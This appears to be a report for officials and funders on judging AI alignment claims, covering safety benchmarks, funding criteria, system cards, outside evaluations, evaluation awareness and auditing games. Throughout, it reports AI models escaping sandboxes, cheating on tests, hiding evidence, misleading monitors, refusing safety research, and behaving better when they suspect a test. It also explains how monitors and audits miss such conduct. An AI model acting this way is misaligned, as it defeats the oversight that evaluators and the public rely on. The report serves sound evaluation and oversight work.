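| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

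For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a developer could raise its scores on those just by training a bigger model.

A benchmark's subject did not reliably predict its correlation. For example, ANLI and jailbreak benchmarks both test resistance to attack. ANLI, a set of language puzzles chosen to fool earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5%. Three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, had correlations between −28% and −43%.

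The choice of formula can affect how much a calibration score depends on accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always says 60%, while model B is right 90% of the time and always says 80%. Only model A is perfectly calibrated. A common measure called the Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, and lower scores are better. Model A gets 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 and model B gets 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, so the worse-calibrated model gets the better score. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, against 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

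### What a high correlation proves

If a benchmark tracks capability this closely, officials can learn little from a newer model's better score except that the model is more capable. They learn more from an improvement on a benchmark such as Sycophancy, on which more capable models did worse. A new model that is both more capable and less sycophantic has probably had training aimed at reducing sycophancy.

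People need truthful models even if bigger models are more truthful anyway, so a high correlation with capability does not prove that a property is unimportant. It also does not prove that a particular paper's method only improved capability, because the study compared different models with one another. A researcher can use the same benchmark to isolate a method's effect by testing one model before and after the method is applied. Ren and colleagues accept this but warn that later users of a benchmark often drop such precautions. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported a set of bias questions as a safety measure although the set's creators had included it only for contrast.

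A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since one that produced random numbers would also have a low correlation. The low figures are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −10% to 65%, and the uncertainty is greater still because some of the models are closely related. The study's conclusion that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research goes well beyond the evidence, because correlations among existing benchmarks cannot show which problems will matter in future systems. Ren and colleagues also left out fields without established benchmarks, such as detecting hidden backdoors.

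The results describe the models of 2024. Ren and colleagues recommended reassessing benchmarks as training methods change, and they released their code so that others can run the analysis on newer models. Researchers have since built tests designed to separate behaviour from capability. MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Ren and several of the same colleagues, checks whether a model under pressure will contradict its own beliefs. It does not count repeating a misconception the model believes as a lie, whereas TruthfulQA penalises both errors and lies. Petri, an open-source tool also from 2025, replaces fixed questions with an AI auditor that invents scenarios and converses with the model under test over several turns. To measure capability, researchers can now use the published Epoch Capabilities Index instead of building their own measure.

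### What funders ask for

Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing arises: people assume that anything from a safety team is safety work, companies want good publicity, and researchers frame capability work as safety work to win grants, which can cost funders money directly.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funds outside research through its Alignment Project. It judges first-stage applications on five criteria, the first being whether the research fits the project's objectives. The 2025 timetable in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor. In the first round, UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reported that a second round, with grants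 of £50,000 to £1 million, was due to open that summer.

Charitable funders also define what they want largely by subject. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), offered roughly $40 million over five months for work on a list of research areas. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* invited work on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI, with grants of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in the other.

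Relevance to a subject is a weak filter by itself. A project on supervising AI systems that outperform people would fit many funders' lists. If it measured success with QuALITY, it could meet its target by producing a model that reads better. To guard against this, a funder can ask for four things in each proposal:

- **A stated threat.** The applicant names the failure that the work should prevent, such as coding agents deleting tests, and explains why more capable models would not avoid it anyway.
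- **A measurable outcome.** The proposal specifies the benchmark, the starting score and the expected improvement, and includes a capability test before and after.
- **Independence.** Someone with no stake in the result checks it, and the applicant discloses who else is paying.
- **Openness.** The applicant lists in advance the code, data and models that the project will release.

The Alignment Project itself has difficulty being independent, because OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of its £27 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. UK AISI runs the selection, which limits the companies' influence, but a researcher who hopes for another grant may still hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding about a sponsor's model.

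### Marks of checkable research

Navaie's review of ten alignment papers, described earlier, found no evidence that anyone had independently checked the papers' main claims. Readers who cannot repeat an experiment can at least look for signs that others could repeat it.

The most basic sign is that the researchers have released their code, data and models. Outsiders can then rerun the experiment and see exactly what it measured. If the result depends on a private model, outsiders can only try the method on a different one, and a disappointing outcome may be due to the model rather than the method.

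Naming one method and a target score before a test protects a team and its readers from mistaking luck for improvement. Suppose a team tries 150 training methods that have no effect, and random error in each test score has a standard deviation of about 5 points. On average, the best of the 150 will appear to improve the model by about 13 points. Retesting that method on new questions also protects against this error.

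Papers that include negative results are more credible. A reader who sees only the successful method cannot tell how many attempts the team made or where the method fails.

Replication by outsiders is the strongest sign that alignment work is real, provided the outsiders are independent. A second team at the same company may share the first team's tools, assumptions and interest in the outcome.

### An example: automated alignment researchers

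In August 2026 Anthropic published a study that meets some of these standards. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct bad behaviour in other models. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

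For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote the code. A monitoring program, also based on Opus 4.8, rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied behaviour from a stronger model. If the program approved a method, the agent used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings and tried again.

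Chen and colleagues scored a method by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half the gap. For each failure, they combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%.

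The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to almost all the Petri audits.

The study's code and benchmarks are public, and its main experiments used models that anyone can download. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so an outsider could rerun the search for one failure for about $1,000 in agent fees, plus the cost of chips. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) and Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*, 2026) reported related successes and also released code. But both projects came at least partly from the same Anthropic fellowship programme, so neither is an independent replication.

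Before each training run, the agent had to write a short description of its method, which it could not change after the results came in. The description did not include a forecast of the score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their headline figures are too high because each is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Results on the unseen benchmarks are therefore better evidence than the 26% to 96% range.

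They also report several unfavorable results. Starting the agents from human researchers' ideas did not help, and training against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over to others. They found 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. The true number could be higher, since the monitor was another copy of the model it was monitoring.

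Chen and colleagues do not treat their comparison with people as a direct contest, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods and could not test and revise them. On deception, Anthropic reports that automated methods closed 85% of the gap and human ones 20%, but the first figure averages the best method from each run, while the second averages all the human proposals. Anthropic also says that its best automated method did 20% better than the best human one, which is a fairer comparison and a much smaller lead.

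The study's weakest point is the methods' effect on capability. Anthropic's summary says the methods worked "without degrading capabilities". *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper, gives the scores behind this claim. General knowledge scores held steady or improved for eight of the ten failures, but scores for following instructions fell for all ten, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

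Those methods passed because the capability check was lenient. It rejected a method only if the new score's margin of error lay entirely below the old score's. On a test of 200 prompts, a score of 75% has a margin of about 6 points either way, so a model can lose about 12 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged. No single drop was conclusive, but all ten scores fell. If the methods had no effect on this skill, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. Anthropic warns in its summary that the methods may have harmed capabilities the study did not measure, but does not mention the drop in this skill, which the study did measure.

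### Work that improves both safety and capability

Chen and colleagues count following instructions as a capability, while Ren and colleagues say that alignment tests commonly measure it. It is both, because a coding agent that understands instructions better is more useful to customers and less likely to delete a file by mistake.

Much useful alignment research also improves capability, so a funder that paid only for work with no effect on capability would reject much of it. Some researchers argue that alignment needs dedicated work even where it improves along with capability, because a model's skills may carry over to new situations when its good behaviour does not, which would produce a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. People who study how to supervise superhuman AI similarly say that their work is necessary by definition, even if better supervision also helps companies train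 stronger models.

Ren and colleagues reply that if bigger models will solve a problem anyway, safety money should go to problems that will remain or get worse. They add that a method that improves both behaviour and capability may still increase the total danger, because the more capable models in their data knew much more that could help someone build weapons. And if supporters of alignment research worry about rare failures that persist in stronger models, they want benchmarks that capture those failures, which the usual ones missed.

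Their first reply depends on a forecast that a problem will fade as models grow. Such forecasts can be wrong, and waiting for a bigger model doesn't help people who use the current one. But GPT-5's 76% cheating rate on altered programming tasks supports their broader point that some failures persist in very capable models, and extra research money makes the clearest difference for those failures.

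Funders can avoid choosing between these positions for each project by asking how much a method improved behaviour beyond what its gain in capability would explain. Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point of capability score goes with 5 extra points on a safety benchmark. A new method raises a model's capability score by 1 point and its safety score by 12. About 5 of those 12 points would probably have come with the added capability anyway, and the other 7 are the method's own contribution. Ren and colleagues call this extra gain differential safety progress. If the safety score had risen by only 5 points, the funder would have paid for capability research. Estimating differential safety progress requires capability scores from before and after the method is applied, and a benchmark on which enough other models have been tested.

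### What papers cannot show

A company's papers are a poor measure of how much effort it puts into alignment. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capability methods secret and reputational reasons to publish safety work, so alignment may take up a much larger share of a company's papers than of its budget. The amount of computing behind a paper also has little to do with the attention it gets. The main experiments by Chen and colleagues involved about 1,600 training runs of roughly half an hour on one chip, or some 800 chip-hours, which a cluster of 1,000 chips could do in under an hour. Only the company's logs and accounts would show alignment's true share, as with OpenAI's 20% pledge.

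Papers also rarely show whether a company uses a method on its products. Anthropic came close to testing this when it had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favours the agent's solution, because the agent was optimising for the same Petri audit used to score it. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, because the early version is not public.

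The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but does not state in its summary how much data that procedure uses. The paper makes comparisons that are easier to check, with two published training procedures for open models that used about 300,000 and 1.4 million examples, roughly 125 and 580 times as many.

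Anthropic says it will keep studying the approach on production-grade models, but doesn't say whether it has trained any released model this way. It might have good reason not to use it in products, since customers would notice if a model became worse at following instructions. An official who wants to know whether a published method protects the public has to ask the company about a specific product, and either see its training records or get a formal written answer.

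## Published test results from developers and outside testers

An official who wants to know how a particular product behaves can start with the system card its developer publishes on release. Unlike most research papers, a system card reports tests on the model that customers will use. The developer runs most of these tests itself, though outside testers sometimes contribute a few pages, and some publish their own findings.

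### How an alignment evaluation works

To measure how often a model misbehaves, testers put it in a scenario where it could, grade what it does and report the share of runs that went wrong. Anthropic did this to find out whether its models would break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain what a program does. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company weakened a sandbox and tested more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

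These figures are good evidence that Mythos 5.2 breaks out less than Mythos 5.1 in such tests. They don't show that Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5, because a gap of 0.2 percentage points in 1,800 scenarios is about four failures, which could easily be chance. They also don't predict how often a customer's agent will break out, since Anthropic chose tasks that reward escaping and most customers' tasks do not.

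Failure rates depend heavily on the scenarios tested, as with GPT-5's cheating rates. Opus 5.5 cheated on 2.8% of Ghosh's impossible puzzles, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a rate of about 30% on an unfinished benchmark that tempts models to cheat. Both figures may be correct, so a buyer has to judge which scenarios are more like the work the model will do.

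Grading is easy when a program can check whether the model opened a forbidden file. Deciding whether a model misled its user is harder, and developers often leave that decision to another AI model, called a judge. In an automated audit such as Petri, the judge scores each conversation's transcript. If the judge comes from the same family as the model under test, it may share that model's blind spots.

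Human graders can also be fooled. When peralice skimmed some runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the explanations from the model, Fable 5.2, were so convincing that the grader seemed faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a developer reports no failures in 300 runs. By the 3/*n* rule explained earlier, it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

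The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but developers often run the same scenario several times. If the 300 runs are 10 attempts at each of 30 scenarios, and the model does the same thing on every attempt, the developer has learned about only 30 situations and the limit rises to about 9.5%. Separately, if the grader notices only half of all failures, 300 clean runs support a claim of "below 2%" rather than "below 1%".

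The limit also applies only to situations like the ones tested, so a ministry can learn very little from 300 clean programming tasks about an agent that will answer its email. To interpret a clean result, a reader needs the number of different scenarios, the number of runs of each, the grader's error rate and example scenarios.

### The Claude Opus 5.5 system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In an earlier card, Anthropic listed the main kinds of evidence it combines in its alignment assessments: reports from staff who tried the model, automated monitoring of its use inside the company, a review of training data, an automated behavioral audit and external testing.

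Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the model achieved the best scores to date on the behavioral audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that in a test of whether models respect the limits set for them, Opus 5.5 tried to get around those limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic described every attempt as low severity and self-reported.

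| Anthropic's claim | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Best audit scores of any model to date | Run a public audit tool such as Petri on the released models and compare them | Anthropic's own scenarios, judge and scoring |
| About 85% fewer attempts to get around limits | Build a similar test and look for a similar drop | The counts behind the percentage, and that every attempt was minor and self-reported |
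| External evaluators tested the model before release | Read what the evaluators published | That they had the access and time they needed |
| Low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment | Judge whether the published argument is sound | Internal incidents, monitoring records and unpublished results |

An outsider who repeats the tests may not be testing quite the same system. For example, Anthropic sends most cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a tester with ordinary access who tries to get a newer model to break into a computer system may get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

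"Best to date" only compares a model with earlier ones, so the standard it sets can be low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, also called that model the company's most aligned. If Opus 5.5 tries to get around its limits 85% less often than Opus 5, then Opus 5 did so nearly seven times as often.

Anthropic's "low" risk rating is a judgement rather than a measurement. Anthropic had rated the risk from earlier models as very low. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Its alignment assessments had supported the lower rating until then, which suggests that officials should give incidents at least as much weight as audit scores. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, also concluded in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the ratings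 depend on judgement, although he tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 was low.

The card also reports unfavourable findings, which deserve more weight. Tested without the extra safeguards it has in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in agent tasks less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Mowshowitz, in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, notes two more weaknesses that Anthropic acknowledges. The model sometimes accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify and sometimes dismisses its own doubts. An official planning to let the model act on emailed instructions should find these findings more useful than the audit score.

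Outside testing of Opus 5.5 added little evidence about its alignment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems perform long, difficult tasks, had access to the model for 10 business days and tried it on five tasks to find out whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR wrote that its summary did not attempt to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic's announcement mentions METR's testing immediately before the audit result, so a hurried reader might think METR had confirmed that the model was aligned.

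### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published a separate evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the unedited reasoning it writes before answering. METR also received a setup guide for outside assessors and OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

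METR then had to decide how to count the cheating. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 8 honestly, cheats on 7 and fails 5. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 62% if the tester excludes those 7 tasks. Because the time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, this choice can change it enormously, as it did for Sol.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
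|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure gives a model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for skills it may not have. METR instead relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Measurement was still a problem in November, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder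 to measure".

METR's testing focused on capability, but its report also contains evidence about alignment. METR concluded from its own observations and incidents OpenAI shared that Sol had overt undesirable tendencies, including cheating and hiding misbehaviour. In one kind of incident, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR nonetheless found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, and inferred that OpenAI would probably also catch worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

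By the same reasoning, METR warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that testers cannot rule this out with ordinary tests before release, and would need deep access to a company's internal systems to do so. The warning applies to any steep fall in misbehaviour, including those Anthropic reported for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. A buyer would need to know how the company achieved the fall before treating it as good news.

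METR said at the start of its report that it had worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. In a footnote, it said that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR did report that Sol's cheating rate was unusually high, but the absence of a worse finding is weaker evidence than it would be if METR could publish freely.

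### Rivals and governments as testers

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their tests of each other's public models. Both had relaxed some of their external safeguards to allow the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more wrong answers.

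A rival makes a good tester in some ways, because it has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. It also uses tests the other company has probably not trained against. But the two companies may have been lenient with each other, since each knew the other would publish too. All the models were already on the market, so the exchange could not affect the decision to release them.

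Government institutes have less commercial interest in the result. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when used as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed sabotage. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety-relevant research tasks. Refusals are easier to notice than sabotage, but they would still reduce the amount of safety research done at a laboratory that relied on these models.

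More recently, according to Help Net Security, the institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its November release, alongside METR and another outside group, Frontier Design. A procurement officer who sees the institute's name in a release announcement can learn from it that testing took place. To learn how the model did, the officer needs the findings, the access the institute had and the questions it asked. The institute has written that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

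### Models that recognise a test

All these testers face the problem of evaluation awareness. The simplest way to detect it is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this possibility in roughly 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit.

That method misses a model that recognises a test without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of the internal signals of a model called Mythos Preview, which found unspoken awareness of being tested about eight times as often as spoken awareness. In June, Anthropic called Mythos 5's rates of awareness significant and acknowledged that the model did not always put it into words.

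For its newest models, Anthropic uses a stricter definition. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal signals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice it made.

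| Model | What Anthropic counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Remarks about being in a test | About 13% |
| Mythos Preview | Remarks about being in a test | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | Unspoken awareness, found in internal signals | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | Internal awareness that shaped a choice | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Internal awareness that shaped a choice | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | Internal awareness that shaped a choice | 36% |
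| Mythos 5.2 | Internal awareness that shaped a choice | 43% |

The last four figures are comparable and rise steadily. They cannot be compared with Sonnet 4.5's 13%, because Anthropic counted something different for that figure. How often a model mentions being tested has also not shown how aware of tests it is. Mythos Preview mentioned tests far less often than Sonnet 4.5, but it had more awareness than it expressed.

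Officials cannot work out how much to discount a good result from the rate of awareness alone. cheema complains that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The size of the discount depends on which runs the model recognises. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of runs, and the model recognised 43% of the runs as tests and behaved perfectly in all of those. If it would otherwise have misbehaved equally often in both groups, the true rate is 1% divided by 0.57, or about 1.8%, a modest correction. But the scenarios with the strongest temptations may also be the easiest to recognise. If the model would otherwise have misbehaved in 20% of the runs it recognised, the true rate is nearly 10%.

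In an outside experiment, peralice took a scenario in which Anthropic's models tended to cheat and added a line at the start stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it.

peralice did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative and tried the added line in only one scenario. The drop has a more innocent explanation than deception, too. A model told that it is in a benchmark might reasonably decide that a shortcut would spoil the measurement. But the result matters for a buyer either way, because no such line will appear in the buyer's own tasks, and the 34% rate is then the better guide to this kind of task.

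### What testers do about evaluation awareness

More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise. Anthropic was already filtering its audit scenarios for realism in 2025, and for Opus 5.5 it added longer tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Realism helps less as models get better at spotting small inconsistencies, and Anthropic admits that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are more suspicious of tests, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It therefore also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and research into the models' internal workings.

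Testers can also change what a model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, did this with OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed passages from the model's reasoning in which it considered whether it was being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the two edits had opposite effects, as expected, the experiment is fairly strong evidence that o3 behaved better when it suspected a test.

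A third method, which researchers call steering, is to suppress the model's internal signals associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this to Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. The increase in Opus 4.6 was modest, according to Anthropic's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This evidence is not conclusive, because suppressing these signals may change more than the model's belief about being tested. For example, it may make the model worse at reasoning or less careful in general.

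An outsider who can only send queries cannot use either of these methods. Apollo Research argues that testers should therefore assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. It recommends that outside evaluators receive at least the following:

- the raw chain of thought, the model's internal signals and the tools it uses
- permission to train the model further, and versions with weaker safeguards
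- any steering method that the company uses in its own tests
- the same access as the company's own evaluators, unless the company shows that they don't need it

Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, since deeper access would make its work more valuable. The o3 experiment still supports it, because no one could have done the experiment through an ordinary account. Ordinary access is also getting narrower. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic now stops new account holders from editing Opus 5.5's earlier context, to make the model harder to copy. This restriction would probably also stop an independent researcher from repeating Apollo's experiment on Opus 5.5.

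Deeper access would help testers most with a model that hides what it is doing. Apollo Research argues that safety training can teach a model to stop expressing a bad goal without removing it, and that internal signals are harder to disguise than words. If that is right, tests that examine a model's internals (white-box tests) will stay useful for longer than tests that examine only its outputs (black-box tests). But the methods for reading internal signals are imperfect, and a white-box test that finds no problem has the same statistical limits as any other test that finds none.

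### Whether evaluations mainly help the companies

Some critics of AI companies think that outside evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that a test protects the public only if someone has to act on a bad result, and that in most cases nobody has to. They also object that outsiders currently have to show that a system is dangerous, when a company building something that experts consider potentially catastrophic ought to show that it is safe.

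Their third complaint is that evaluators depend on the companies they assess. The companies decide who gets access, when and under what confidentiality terms, and many evaluators used to work for them. Charities and taxpayers often pay for the work, which the companies can then mention in their announcements. METR's work on Opus 5.5 fits much of this description, since Anthropic controlled access, paid nothing, could edit the summary and advertised the testing when it released the model.

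METR accepts part of the criticism. In its report on Sol, it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight or accountability. But it defended the arrangement as a way to work out, without the friction of a formal relationship, how third-party evaluations should operate. It also argued that companies will share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, and that it is reasonable for them to check a report for secrets.

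Other defenders of evaluations reply that laws in the EU, California and New York already require developers to assess or disclose some risks, and that lawmakers can hardly demand good tests before anyone knows how to run them. Apollo Research also links evaluations to government policy, asking governments to write deeper access into official guidance and procurement rules.

The critics are right that a voluntary test does not stop a release, and that an evaluator who needs a company's permission for the next test has a reason to be polite about the current one. Their claim that evaluations mainly serve as publicity fits less well with the Sol report, in which METR said that OpenAI's new model cheated more than any other it had tested in that setup. OpenAI could have blocked parts of the report, so it either accepted the embarrassment or thought that blocking them would look worse.

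A government that buys AI systems can fix some of these problems without waiting for legislation. It can make access for its chosen evaluator a condition of the contract, pay the evaluator itself, and keep the right to publish the findings. It also has to decide before the test what result would make it refuse the model. Otherwise, the company can respond to a bad result by promising to do better next time.

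## Experiments on auditors: what access and pay do to their findings

A clean audit report means little if auditors seldom catch insincere companies. Nobody can measure what share of a commercial model's faults auditors find, because nobody has a complete list of those faults. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model, give the model to auditors who do not know what the fault is, and count how often the auditors find it.

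These exercises, called auditing games, test what auditors can find with different kinds of access. They reveal little about whether auditors report what they find when the audited company pays them. Economists tested that in a randomised trial with polluting factories in India.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to engage in reward hacking and conceal that aim. Four human teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model, and three of them identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

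Some methods in that study exploit the conversation format. A model that has learned to conceal information when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it when an auditor has it write the user's next message or continue plain text.

Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. Three of the four succeeded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The organisers also cannot repeat the game with the same people, who now know the answer, and there are few experts to replace them.

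### Automated auditors

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reported how AI agents did at the same game. The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal signals. In one example, those tools led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this.

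The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Pooling helps because a single successful attempt can be enough. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognise the right answer among ten conflicting reports.

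Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning, which is evidence for giving auditors more than chat access. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Anthropic built two other agents. The first designs tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The second looks for anything worrying in a model by holding hundreds of probing conversations with it. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

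### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passing impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, then trained the models not to confess to it, at two levels of strength.

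An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now outdated model, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It listed ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| What the agent could do | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and read transcripts from Petri, the automated audit tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, and steer the model's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |
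| Chat, and make the model continue many answers that someone else had begun | 51.6% |
| Chat, and make the model write many messages in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, and make the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools had a second AI model write a varied batch of prompts and returned all the answers to the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

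The five white-box tools, which read or alter the model's internals, did less well. On the easiest models they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger training against confession they did nearly 4 percentage points worse than chat alone. Some of the tools distracted the agent with false leads. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have.

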